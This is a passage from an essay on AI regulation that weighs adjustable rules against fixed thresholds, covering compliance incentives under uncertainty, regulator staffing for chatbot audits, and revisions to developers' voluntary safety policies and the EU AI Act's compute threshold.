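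Frequent changes can also make companies ignore a rule, and the more likely they think it is to be dropped, the larger the fine needed to make them comply. Suppose a safeguard costs €1 million, and a company thinks there is a 40% chance that the government will drop the rule before it applies. If the company waits, it saves €1 million if the rule is dropped, but otherwise it pays a fine and still has to build the safeguard. Waiting is cheaper on average if the fine is below about €667,000. If the chance of the rule being dropped is only 10%, waiting is cheaper only if the fine is below about €111,000.

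A legislature can reduce this uncertainty and still keep the rule adjustable if it sets the review dates and the evidence that would justify a change in advance, and leaves only the numbers open. If a developer knows that California will reconsider the one-hour limit every two years, it can build software in which the limit is easy to change. The Omnibus, by contrast, disadvantaged companies that had prepared for August 2026, because they spent money earlier than companies that had gambled on a delay.

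Revising rules also takes people who understand both the technology and the evidence. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) argues that governing institutions favour stability, so rules tend to persist even when new evidence suggests changing them. It also argues that regulators need to be able to improve how they learn. Gardhouse and colleagues find that governments struggle to provide the technical expertise needed to oversee AI agents.

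A California bill on companion chatbots would have the Attorney General write standards for auditors by January 2028 and open a channel for public complaints. A cost analysis by the California Legislature gave no firm number of operators in the state, but cited an estimate of more than 100 such apps in use worldwide. If 100 operators each submitted one audit report a year, and a careful reading took two weeks, the office would need four or five full-time staff just to read them. It would need more staff to investigate, and others to design the studies that could justify changing the limits. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes reviewing such arrangements every three or six months, which seems unrealistic when the EPA could not keep to a five-year review schedule.

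### Fixed thresholds change too

Thresholds also change, and defenders of adjustable rules can cite this if critics argue that such rules are too easy to weaken and that a fixed threshold is safer. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, promised in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause the development of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In place of the promise, the company publishes safety roadmaps and risk reports.

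Competition prompted the change, and nobody had shown that the models were less dangerous than assumed in the old policy. OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its Preparedness Framework was similar. Both companies could rewrite their thresholds without a vote, a hearing or anyone else's consent, so voluntary thresholds are easier to weaken than California's law.

The reply is less convincing against a legal threshold, which a company cannot change by itself. But legal thresholds can change too. The EU AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold of 10²⁵ operations by delegated act. Legislators had good reason to allow this, since the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling.

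Thresholds and adjustable rules both depend on who may revise them and what evidence a revision requires, but they differ in who will push for one. A developer held back by a threshold that has become too strict has good reason to complain, but when a rule has become too weak, the company that knows most about the harm has no reason to ask for a review.
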